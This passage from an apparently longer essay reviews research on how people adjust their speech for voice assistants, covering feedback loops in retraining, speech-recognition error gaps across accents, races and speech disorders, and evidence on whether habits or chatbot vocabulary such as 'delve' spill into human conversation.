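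A company could find the fault by comparing success rates for clipped and natural requests, or by looking at what new customers say first. These figures would still need careful interpretation, because people may save full sentences for harder tasks.

### Training on adjusted requests

Companies also use logs to train the next version of a system, which creates a loop like the one Gillespie described. Since 2020, computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this problem called performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested.

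The theory distinguishes between a stable model and an optimal one. Write D(A) for the data that people produce while model A is in use, and Risk for the average error. Then:

A is stable if Risk(A, D(A)) ≤ Risk(B, D(A)) for every alternative B.

A is optimal if Risk(A, D(A)) ≤ Risk(B, D(B)) for every alternative B.

The test for stability compares every model on data that the released model, A, has helped to produce, while the test for optimality judges each alternative on the data it would produce itself. Optimality is much harder to check because the company would have to know how people would behave with models it has never released. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

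A second invented example applies this to voice assistants. Model A is the original, and Model B handles natural wording much better but clipped wording somewhat worse.

| | Clipped requests | Natural requests | Overall, if 80% are clipped | Overall, if 80% are natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 66% |
| Model B | 80% | 95% | 83% | 92% |

Most people clip their requests while A is in use, so A scores one percentage point higher than B in a test on recent logs. If the company released B and people gradually returned to natural wording, 92% of requests would succeed. But the company would see no reason to switch in its existing logs.

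A short trial with real customers might not help, because people used to model A could keep clipping their phrases when they speak to model B. The basic theory leaves out this kind of habit. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first released, although some extensions allow for memory.

Repeated retraining does not necessarily solve the problem either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out conditions under which it settles on a stable model. The error measure has to be mathematically well behaved, and the data must not shift too much when the model changes. Each round then closes at least a fixed share of the remaining gap to the stable model. If that share is half, at most about 3% of the original gap is left after five rounds. The stable model can still be worse than another one the company could have built.

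The trap in this example depends on B handling clipped requests worse than A. If B matched A's 90% on clipped requests, it would score 91% on the same log, and the company would choose B immediately. So training on adjusted requests doesn't always entrench them. The risk is greatest when making a model better at natural wording makes it worse at clipped wording, or when natural requests become too rare for a model to learn from.

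### What happened with Alexa

No published study seems to have shown an assistant getting worse at understanding ordinary wording because its users had stopped using such wording. The two closest examples come from Amazon, where the software learned from what customers did after a failure.

Ponnusamy and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a system that looked for cases where customers reworded a request within 45 seconds. When many people switched from one wording to another that worked better, the system began to make the substitution itself. For example, it could replace "don't ever play that song again" with "thumbs down this song". In a test lasting more than two weeks, the system reduced the rate of failed requests by over 30%.

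The loop therefore helped most customers, because one person's adjustment saved others from having to make it. But the system could also learn from people who had given up on what they wanted. It rewrote a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" as one for "Carter Four", and the researchers suggest that the first request had often failed for a time, so people had asked for something similar. It also changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs", apparently because frustrated users had tried several requests and ended up with a generic one. Amazon had a separate process for removing bad substitutions like these.

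The second case is a fault in the same system. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, illustrate it with a request for Lorde's song "Team" that Alexa mishears as "play theme". The system learns from customers to replace this with "play team by lorde", which plays the song. But the training method ignores the substitution and credits the success to "play theme". After enough successes, it classifies "play theme" as needing no correction and drops the substitution. The failures return, customers start rewording again, and the cycle repeats.

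Here the software's own correction hides the fault, as the users' clipping did in the earlier example. In both cases, something makes up for a failure and the log shows the wrong cause. The "Team" cycle is an illustration, but the researchers also found that the old method got worse over successive rounds of retraining. They fixed this by having the system track its own substitutions and estimate whether each one helped. In a test of nearly six weeks across six languages, the new version had 23% to 31% fewer failures than the old one.

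### Ways out of the loop

Users who leave might seem to put the most pressure on a company, but they also take their data with them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that some users abandon after each round, depending on how often it fails them. In a simple version, the share who leave equals the error rate. If 1,000 new people join a group in every round and the error rate stays constant, the size of the group levels off at:

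1,000 / error rate

A group with a 10% error rate levels off at 10,000 people, and one with a 20% error rate at 5,000. The second group supplies half as much data, so a company that trains its next model to reduce the average error will give that group less weight. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but small random differences grew until, after 500 rounds, almost no data came from one of them.

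People who keep using a system but refuse to adjust their phrasing leave more useful evidence of its failures. Someone who keeps asking Alexa in full sentences and says "stop" when it gets them wrong adds a failure to the log each time. Users can also correct a system more deliberately, as Johanna Burai did in her media campaign about Google's pictures of hands, which Velkova and Kaun studied as a case of user resistance. But most people who want a light turned on will use whatever phrasing works.

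Companies can do more by changing how they train their systems. Zhang and Yu's customer-service model did best when it was trained on messages in several styles. Hashimoto and colleagues gave extra weight to the cases a model handles worst, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In a test of autocomplete software, this made users in the minority group more satisfied. Neither study tracked whether users then adjusted their phrasing less.

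A company can also tell people that the system has changed. In October 2019, Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* announced that a language model called BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. The old software missed the importance of "to" in a query about a Brazilian traveller to the USA and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Google said people typed in "keyword-ese" partly because its search engine failed to understand complex or conversational queries, and encouraged them to use less of it. Companies rarely acknowledge, as Google did here, that their errors have shaped how people write. The announcement includes no figures on whether anyone took the advice.

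Competition might help in a similar way, because someone who buys a rival's smart speaker has a reason to try ordinary speech again. The rival may also have less data from people who have already adjusted. Amazon and Google now both advertise assistants that understand natural requests, evidently because they think this will attract customers. But there is little direct evidence that switching products weakens people's habits, and Lotze's work suggests that a new owner may well still say "kitchen light on" to the rival's device.

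## Who has to adjust most, and what does it cost them?

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. Saying "kitchen light on" is a small adjustment for someone whose accent the software handles well, but others can cut a request to three words and still have to repeat it.

Researchers usually measure these mistakes by the word error rate, which compares the transcript with what the speaker said:

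word error rate = (words replaced + words missed + words added) / words spoken

If the software transcribes "turn on the kitchen sink light" as "turn on the kitchen think light", it has one word in six wrong, an error rate of 17%.

### Unequal recognition

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as wide when both groups said identical phrases, so pronunciation probably mattered more than vocabulary or grammar. The averages understate the difference in how often transcripts were practically useless. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* describes a further test on samples of about 15 seconds. The software got at least half the words wrong in over 20%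 of Black speakers' samples, but in fewer than 2% of white speakers'.

Other groups had similar trouble with the systems of that period. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), Scott, Liang and colleagues tested four commercial products in 2022 on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Error rates averaged 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. Each group had only four speakers.

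Newer systems still show a gap. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine downloadable models on about 26,500 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. Every model had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. Over ten six-word requests, that is about five errors for a Black speaker and fewer than two for a white speaker.

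OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had error rates of 10.25% and 9.42% for the two groups, which is not a statistically significant gap, but it made more mistakes with both groups than the Qwen model did. A Black user would have to repeat herself less often with the Qwen model, even though its accuracy is less equal across the two groups.

Noise can also affect speakers unequally. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise to another set of recordings, the Qwen model's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but did not rise for Canadian ones. Waiting for a quiet room may therefore matter more for some people than for others.

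Models that hold spoken conversations also do better with some accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports how often two of them answered spoken questions correctly:

| Speaker's accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

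Accuracy is high for everyone, but speakers with a Mandarin accent got almost twice as many wrong answers as speakers of General American.

These gaps have not reliably shrunk as the software has improved. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gap look as large as possible, and the recordings did not include African American English.

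A newer system could also be much worse for a particular accent than the one released before it. In one case, a Meta system was 65 percentage points worse than an earlier OpenAI system, though this is closer to what a user might face after switching brands than after an update.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two features of the dialect, shortened word endings ("tes'" for "test") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("She happy"), in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. A shortened ending mostly affected the transcription of that one word, whereas a missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these features did not consistently shrink. A speaker who wanted fewer errors would probably gain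 more by adding "is" than by pronouncing the final "t", but that means changing her grammar as well as her pronunciation.

Some people have no chance to adjust their speech for the machine because they are talking to another person while it transcribes them. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, studied software that transcribed patients' conversations with nurses at home. With one Amazon service, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

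Error rates also leave out people whose language a system doesn't support at all, because there is no transcript to check for errors. These people can adjust only by speaking another language. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole as examples of unsupported languages.

### Changing "my regular talk"

In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied how such errors affect the people who encounter them. The researchers, most of them at Stanford and Google, recruited 30 African American adults from a screening survey of 1,865 people. For two weeks, the participants kept a diary of their experiences with voice technology, partly on video. They also re-created a bad experience and tried an assigned task, such as getting directions to a grocery store.

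Of the 30 participants, 28 said they had changed the way they talked to get different results. One said that speaking "real clear" and avoiding the slang of "my regular talk" usually worked. Another noticed that she got different results when she didn't use her dialect. Some gave up on voice and did the task by hand.

That 93% does not show how common adjustment is among Black users, because the researchers accepted only people who had experienced errors and already believed that their way of speaking was the cause. They also asked whether participants had *ever* changed their speech, so someone who did it once counted the same as someone who did it daily. The study had no participants from other groups, so it cannot show that Black users adjust more often than others, although the error rates make that likely.

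The diaries are better evidence of how the errors felt. When the technology failed, 77% of participants felt frustrated, about half felt angry and about a third felt anxious. Having to change their speech also bothered 67% of them and made 17% self-conscious.

Most participants blamed the technology. Nine said that its makers had not designed it for accents or slang, and six said it didn't understand their speech patterns. Five blamed themselves, for example for speaking too fast. Mengesha and colleagues write that participants attributed errors to their race rather than to the system, which doesn't match these answers. But when the researchers asked directly, 54% agreed that they had to change how they talked because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, and 32% disagreed. Someone can believe that errors happen because she is Black and still hold the company responsible.

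The diaries show what people thought they changed. To measure how people's voices actually changed, Cohn, Mengesha and two colleagues recorded 19 Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology. The participants asked the same questions as if speaking to a voice assistant, to someone close to them and to a stranger. They made 153 recordings in total, or about eight each (AIP Publishing, *Machine Listening*, 2024).

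The participants spoke more slowly and in a flatter tone when they imagined a voice assistant, whereas the children Cohn and colleagues recorded raised their pitch. A group of mostly younger adults in California also spoke more slowly to Alexa. The imagined-assistant experiment had no comparison group of other speakers, so it shows that these participants adjusted, but not that they adjusted more than anyone else.

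Participants in the diary study said they dropped slang and spoke differently from usual, but the experiment measured only speed and pitch. People can speak more slowly and flatly without changing their dialect. Counting how often the people in the experiment said "tes'" or left out "is" with each imagined listener would show whether they also changed their dialect.

### Lawrence and the satnav

Halcyon Lawrence, a scholar of technical communication who spoke Caribbean English, described in her essay "Siri Disciplines" a voice navigation system that understood her only when she imitated a white American accent. She concluded that "to impose an accent upon another is violent" (quoted in Prinos, Patwari and Power, 2024, *Speaking of accent*).

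Speech recognition can discipline speakers without anyone giving an order. A driver who gets directions only when she uses the accepted accent learns to use it instead of her own. Lawrence regarded an accent as part of a person's identity. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, she called having to change it cruel and compared it to being expected to take off the colour of her skin.

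One objection is that people also change how they speak for one another. Many speak differently to their grandmother and to a bank manager, and few would call that violent. Lawrence answered, "I don't get to negotiate with these devices". She said she had to adapt her own speech first.

If a new colleague didn't catch a street name, Lawrence might repeat it, then correct him if he guessed wrong. After a few weeks, he may follow her easily. Prinos and colleagues explain that listeners can become fluent in an accent they never speak, so communication depends on the listener's experience as well as the speaker's pronunciation. With the navigation system, Lawrence had to do all the adjusting, much like the people who spoke to Alexa in Song and colleagues' experiment.

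But human listeners don't always negotiate either. A job applicant may have little more choice of accent than Lawrence had in her car, and Prinos and colleagues note that American employers can legally dismiss someone whose accent "seriously interferes" with their work. An interviewer may also think less of the applicant, which a satnav cannot do. Lawrence's contrast is therefore best seen as a difference of degree. A person can learn to understand an unfamiliar accent but may refuse to, whereas her navigation system gave her no way to teach it hers.

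Newer assistants that accept corrections narrow this difference a little, but each correction covers only one word, and the user may have to repeat it the next day.

Another reply is that better software will solve the problem. If systems almost always understood Lawrence and other Caribbean speakers in their own accents, she would have nothing to negotiate and her objection would lose most of its practical force. Recent measurements give this reply some support, since current models can answer most questions correctly in every accent tested. But average accuracy can improve without much benefit to people like her. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports for the systems they studied, and only 12 gave any consideration to a range of accents.

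### How would a German say it?

Selim, a postgraduate student in Germany, uses Alexa in English because it doesn't offer Turkish. To play a song by the Turkish singer İbrahim Tatlıses, he pronounces the first name with an English "r", moves the stress to the first syllable and shortens a vowel. He is one of ten Turkish-speaking newcomers to Germany whom Leblebici interviewed and observed between 2021 and 2023 (*Stylizing the Ideal User*).

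Nearly all the interviewees had trouble with names that were neither English nor German. Leblebici argues that the assistants' language settings imply an ideal user who speaks one national language in its standard form. The interviewees worked out how this person would sound and spoke that way. One was proud of getting Siri to call a Turkish contact by pronouncing the name as a German might. Erdem, an engineer, had Siri repeat each name before dialling and copied its pronunciation the next time.

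They were in effect doing what the navigation system had made Lawrence do, but they often laughed about it. When they exaggerated the foreign pronunciation for Leblebici, they were usually making fun of the device and the user it seemed designed for. Selim recorded Alexa mangling his friends' names and sent them the recordings. They were more matter-of-fact about wake words. Selin, a student, found that "Echo" needed a longer, German-sounding vowel, so she chose "Alexa" instead. Alp said "Hey Siri" with a Turkish accent when he wanted to talk about the assistant without waking it.

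The adjustment may have done harm despite the joking, and it didn't always work. Leblebici watched Selim try his English pronunciation of "Ibrahim" on Alexa, which kept playing other songs.

These were mostly stories told to a researcher who had also moved from Turkey, and the tellers may have exaggerated to make them better. Selim's Alexa history for the week before his first interview was mostly commands to change the volume, skip songs or stop the music. He seldom needed to say a Turkish name to Alexa, perhaps because he had learned not to bother.

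### When the error teaches the wrong lesson

Speech recognition may fail for people who stammer, even when it handles their accent well. In *Analysis and Tuning of a Voice Assistant System for Dysfluent Speech*, Mitra, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2021) recorded 18 adults who stammer making typical requests, such as asking for the weather. They compared each transcript with what the person had meant to say, so a repeated sound transcribed as an extra word counted as an error.

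| Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Fluent | 5.65% |
| Mild stammer | 8.39% |
| Moderate stammer | 16.64% |
| Severe stammer | 47.86% |

Most of the additional errors were extra words, as in "what is my brothers add add add address". Short requests did better, probably because each word is another chance to stammer. Brief wording may therefore help people who stammer more than it helps fluent speakers.

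Some techniques that people use to control a stammer also caused errors. One participant said "ah" before most words, and another stopped and restarted phrases. Someone who notices that Siri does worse when she uses her technique has a reason to drop it, even if it helps her speak to people. People could plausibly pick up unhelpful habits from a device this way, but Mitra and colleagues measured the software's errors and did not follow what the speakers did next.

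The Apple team showed that the company could do some of the adjusting instead. By changing two settings that control how the software weighs sounds against likely phrases, they cut the average error rate from 19.29% to 14.58% without retraining the system.

Similar problems affect people with Parkinson's disease, which often makes speech quiet and indistinct. In *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties*, Mills, Kernohan and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research in which people with the disease complained that they had to repeat themselves and that devices stopped listening before they had finished. If a smart speaker cuts someone off and then says, "Sorry, I didn't get that," he may think he was unclear and speak louder, or he may rush to finish in time, which could make his speech less clear. He needed the device to wait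 longer before cutting him off, an option some Amazon devices offer in their accessibility settings. Again, nobody in this research measured whether misleading error messages change how people speak over time.

Some people with Parkinson's welcome the pressure to adjust. Mills and colleagues describe an invented patient, John, who feels as if he is shouting when his family can barely hear him. His smart speaker fails to understand about half of his requests, but it responds when he speaks louder, more slowly and more clearly. Each failure reminds him to use the voice he is practising in therapy. Some speech therapists already use smart speakers this way, and patients have reported clearer speech and more confidence, though the evidence is mostly people's own impressions. In the 2026 study, 20 people, including patients, carers and therapists, designed guides and new features for such practice,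 but the study did not test whether anyone's speech improved.

John and Selim both change their pronunciation until a machine responds. John's family can also hear him better as a result, but saying an English-sounding "İbrahim" helps Selim only when he is talking to Alexa.

### Counting the costs

Researchers have measured speech recognition errors much more thoroughly than the burden on users. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech recognition for speakers of African American English and similar varieties. Thirty-one came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from research on how people use computers, and two from linguistics.

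**Time.** No study here timed how long users spend repeating themselves, but the Apple results allow a rough estimate. Before the settings changed, the software identified the right action for 95% of requests from people with a mild stammer and 78% from people with a severe one. At six requests a day, and if every attempt has the same chance of success, that is about two repeats a week for the first group and 12 for the second, or two minutes for the second group at ten seconds per repeat. Most users therefore probably lose little time, but some lose more. One participant with a severe stammer repeated sounds for up to 15 seconds at the start of a request. Correcting dictation can also take longer than typing, as a participant in the diary study complained.

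Remembering how Siri pronounced a friend's name takes mental effort, even if it causes only a short delay. The evidence for this effort comes from users' own accounts, including those of the two-thirds of diary participants who said that changing their speech bothered them. The voice experiments found that people spoke more slowly, but did not measure how tiring this was.

Some people stop using voice assistants that misunderstand them. Erdem gave up Alexa after repeated misunderstandings, and a Scientific American writer stopped using Siri, which recognised her name only in its American pronunciation. These cases don't show how many people quit, and studies of current users will miss most of those who do. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, required participants to use voice technology at least a few times a month.

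Five of the 30 diary participants blamed themselves. The share among Black users in general could well be lower, because the researchers had selected people who thought their way of speaking caused errors.

The burden of concealing one's identity is the hardest to measure, and it was the most important to Lawrence. One diary participant said the technology didn't feel inclusive when "I have to change how I speak and who I am". Selim changed a name and laughed about it. The same alteration can feel like a loss to one person and a performance to another, and a count of altered vowels would not distinguish the two. Lawrence refused to switch accents for a device, which spared her this burden but limited her to what the device could do with her own accent.

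## Do the habits carry over into talk between people?

Selim's English-sounding "İbrahim" would matter more if he started using it with his Turkish friends. People who worry about this kind of spillover often conflate three claims: that giving commands to devices makes people curter with each other, that changing how they speak for machines wears away their accents, and that they pick up chatbots' vocabulary. So far, large numbers of recordings of people talking to each other support only the vocabulary claim, which has the least to do with getting a machine to understand you.

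### A word from a machine

Parents have worried that children who order Alexa around will do the same to people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the simpler question of whether children would use a word learned from a machine when they talked to a person. In a laboratory, 22 children aged five to ten chatted with an animated character on a tablet, while a hidden researcher supplied its lines. The character told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. All 22 learned to use the word, 14 of them without a reminder.

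The children then talked to others who slowed down in the same way but never mentioned "bungo".

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Children said the word matter-of-factly to the second character, but most of those who said it to a parent turned it into a joke. One girl told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" and then tried "Bungo?" Most children waited patiently for the researcher to finish each very slow question, though a few smirked or glanced at their parents. They seem to have judged whom the word was suitable for. They probably hadn't forgotten it, since many had used it minutes earlier and, according to their parents, more than half used it again at home.

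Children can learn a phrase from a machine and use it at home, but this is weak evidence that they would pick up rudeness the same way. "Bungo" was a nonsense word for an odd situation, so children had no ordinary phrase for it to replace. A child who says "next song" to Alexa already knows polite and curt ways of asking a parent for something. The study also lasted only one session, and no comparison group learned the word from a person, so the children might have picked it up from anyone who taught it to them.

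### Commanding a robot, asking a person

Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 young adults to measure their politeness in general and towards digital assistants. They expected a link but found none, according to BYU Marriott's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). If the habit of giving Siri commands carried over easily, people who are curt with Siri should also be curter with other people, so the result counts against a strong effect. But the researchers didn't follow participants over time, so they couldn't see whether anyone had changed. The participants' habits were also fairly settled, and Burton and Gaskin thought children might give a different result.

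An experiment can test cause and effect more directly. In Wen, Hanson and colleagues' *Fresh Start* (2023), 69 adults passed food orders to a robot, Pepper, and then sent one of two human drivers to deliver them. The researchers told each participant to begin every request to the robot with one of three wake words. They counted indirect requests, such as "could you prepare a cheeseburger", and how often participants said "please" to the drivers.

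| Wake word | Indirect requests to the robot | Requests to drivers with "please" |
|---|---|---|
| "Excuse me Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
| "Hey Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
| "Pepper please" | 27% | 46% |

Starting a request with "Pepper please" made people more likely to give the robot a direct command, probably because "prepare a cheeseburger" follows "please" more naturally than "could you" does. Amazon has an optional mode that encourages children to say "please" to Alexa. This result suggests that such a mode can get people to add the word without making the rest of the request gentler.

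Participants did not carry the commands over to their talk with the drivers. Whichever wake word they used, they phrased between 74% and 86% of their requests to people indirectly, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect by nearly five to one. The word "please" did seem to carry over, since people who had to say it to the robot used it with the drivers more often than those who said "Hey". But the experiment had no group that spoke only to people, so "Pepper please" may have increased the use of "please" with the drivers, or "Hey Pepper" may have reduced it.

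An earlier experiment with typed requests, by Wen, Barton and colleagues (2022), had found that indirect phrasing carried over too. The results may differ because participants in the typed experiment doubted that their "human" teammates were human, or because almost everyone is polite when facing a real person. The in-person version is closer to everyday talk at home, but it usually took only five to seven minutes. A habit formed over years of giving commands could still have a different effect.

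### The Newcastle survey

The Life Science Centre in Newcastle surveyed 444 people about smart speakers and accents. According to The Week's *Why smart speakers pose a threat to regional accents*, four in five smart speaker users with strong regional accents said they changed how they spoke so the device would understand them. Of all respondents, 48% were concerned that regional accents might disappear if voice assistants kept selling in the millions.

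Most of these users plausibly did adjust their accents when talking to a device, since speech recognition handles some accents better than others, but they could have gone back to their usual accents with friends. The survey recorded no voices and questioned people only once, so it can't show whether anyone's accent changed over time. The 48% figure counts only how many people were worried. The Week's article doesn't give the number of the 444 who had both a strong accent and a smart speaker.

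People already use different voices for different listeners. Language Hat's *Is Siri Killing the Twang?* quotes Alan Black, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that most people have a "telephone voice" for strangers and a "machine voice" too. Someone can use a telephone voice for decades and still speak to her family as she always has. The experiments by Cohn and colleagues are consistent with this, since people spoke one way to Alexa and another to a person within the same session.

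Laurence White, a speech scientist at Newcastle University, dismissed the idea that smart speakers would make regional accents disappear. He said that people's speech would change in the long term only if they spoke exclusively to such devices every day. This condition may be too strict, since people who move to another region often pick up some of its accent while still talking to their families. But they hear their new neighbours for hours and may want to fit in, whereas the households that Porcheron and colleagues recorded spoke to Alexa only a few times a day.

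### From one speaker to a community

In their 2024 review *Linguistic analysis of human-computer interaction* (*Frontiers in Computer Science*), Georgia Zellou and Nicole Holliday consider when short-term changes in speech might become lasting. People might pick up such changes by imitating the device's voice. In the studies they review, people who repeated words after Siri moved towards its pronunciation, but less than they did with human voices. Older adults moved furthest towards Siri's female voice, which listeners had rated the oldest-sounding of those in the experiment. If people mainly copy voices they like or identify with, a device that talks to millions will not necessarily make them all sound alike.

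The other route is the pressure to be understood. Zellou and Holliday argue that it could have lasting effects because it falls mostly on speakers of non-standard varieties. The pressure grows if people need voice technology for everyday tasks and can't give up on it. The standard variety then gains social power because people get things done by using it. Children could also be affected, since many now hear and talk to devices while they are still learning their language. Zellou and Holliday present all these effects as possibilities and leave the effect on children to future work.

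Some devices have rated people's speech more openly. Amazon's Halo, a fitness tracker released in 2020, scored how positive and energetic its wearers sounded. Holliday and Reed found that it gave lower energy scores to women and to Black speakers. Amazon promoted the feature as a way to improve communication with other people, so Halo users had more reason than smart speaker users to carry a change over into conversation. It is unknown whether anyone changed their speech to improve their scores.

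Even a lasting change in one person's speech would not by itself change a community's accent. If a woman dropped her "regular talk" every day when speaking to her phone and gradually started to do so at home, her neighbours would still have to make the same change, either because their own phones failed to recognise their speech or because they copied her. Their children would then have to grow up with the new pronunciation. The process could stop at any of these points, and better speech recognition would give people less reason to change their speech in the first place.

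### "Delve"

People who have read "delve" many times in ChatGPT's output begin to use it themselves. They are imitating the machine's output rather than adjusting their phrasing to be recognized, since ChatGPT processes "look into" just as well. Even very good evidence of this imitation would therefore not show that accents are fading or that people are becoming curt.

The effect is hard to isolate in writing. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer sites. After ChatGPT's release, the use of 56 words that language models overuse rose about 14% above its earlier trend, while the largest rise among 1,000 comparison lists was about 7%. Liu could not observe which answers a model had helped to write, so some of the rise may have come from pasted text.

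In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech because nobody can paste text into an unscripted conversation. To find words that ChatGPT tends to use more than people do, they had GPT models edit human texts and noted which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They found a rise in such words in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but academics often read from a script. A 2026 version of the study therefore relies mainly on 824,634 podcast episodes, which software had selected for having at least two speakers and sounding spontaneous.

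The researchers then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used synthetic control, which builds a comparison out of other cases, in this instance a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided. They chose a mix whose use had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between "delve" and the mix after the release.

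| Podcasts | Episodes with "delve", 13–18 months after release, compared with the estimate | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

About 44% more science and technology podcast episodes contained "delve" than expected from the comparison (margin of error 22% to 63%). The effect was weak in the general sample, and the word's use fell slightly in sports podcasts.

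A rise in one word would be weak evidence, so Yakura and colleagues also tested the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most. After ChatGPT's release, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight less common. Counting only clear changes, 13 rose and two fell. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept their higher levels of use when "delve" declined. The researchers repeated the test using 28 earlier dates as pretend release dates and found no similar rise.

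They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot by text. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which one the chatbot would use. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

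Because the words were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that a chatbot can influence what people say a few minutes later. The study had no human partner for comparison, though, and Blevins found that people echo ChatGPT about as much as they echo each other. People may also pick up single words more easily than a style of speaking, since those who used the friendly or curt versions of the chatbot NAVI did not clearly adopt its style.

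### Later tests and doubts

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, ran a separate test on 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with half the episodes from before 2022 and half from after. They looked for 34 words associated with AI and found 20 of them. On a weighted average, the frequency of these 20 words rose by about 23%, while that of a set of their synonyms rose by about 3%, a rise that could easily be chance.

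The overall rise did not hold for every word. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the other study's figure, but only from about 30 uses to 50, too few for the increase to be statistically significant. "Realm" and "crucial", two other words that AI supposedly overuses, became significantly less common. "Align" clearly became more common, but these are technology podcasts, and some of the increase may come from people discussing how to align AI with human values. Roughly a quarter of the words came from one show, Lex Fridman's. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause of the overall rise open.

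*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) accepts that people have probably taken up some of these words but argues that this doesn't mean they are all starting to talk alike. If podcasters say "delve" more often but still say "explore", "examine" and "dig into" as much as before, their language has not become less varied. To show convergence, researchers would have to find that people were using the alternatives less.

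Han also points out that nobody has established why "delve" declined. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid it once it became known as an AI word. But later GPT models also used it much less, and both changes happened at about the same time, so the podcast data can't separate the two explanations. The data are counts of episodes and don't track individual speakers, so they also can't show whether the people who took up the word were the ones who dropped it.

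### How to test for carry-over

A convincing study would record the same people over time, talking both to devices and to each other, and compare them with a similar group without the devices. For smart speakers, researchers could recruit families that don't own one, give half of them a speaker immediately and the rest a year later, and record ordinary conversation in every home before and during that year. If people became curt with the speaker but not with their families, they would have learned a separate way of talking to machines.

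The comparison group matters because families change anyway, for instance as children get older. Suppose that bare commands rise from 40% to 46% of requests between family members in homes with a smart speaker, and from 40% to 44% in homes without one. The effect of the device is then only the difference between the two increases:

(46 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 2 percentage points

The same recordings could reveal changes in pronunciation, although a year is probably too short for accents to shift. Researchers would need to follow children for much longer, and record their friends who had no device, to find out whether a change was spreading.

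It would be hard to find a group with no exposure to chatbots' wording, because people who never use a chatbot still read emails and articles that one helped to write. Researchers could instead build on the picture-guessing experiment by giving every participant a chatbot for several months, randomly varying which synonyms each person's chatbot used most, and recording the participants talking with friends. AI companies already make a cruder version of this change whenever they release a model that uses different words more often, and Han proposes checking whether people's speech later changes in the same way.
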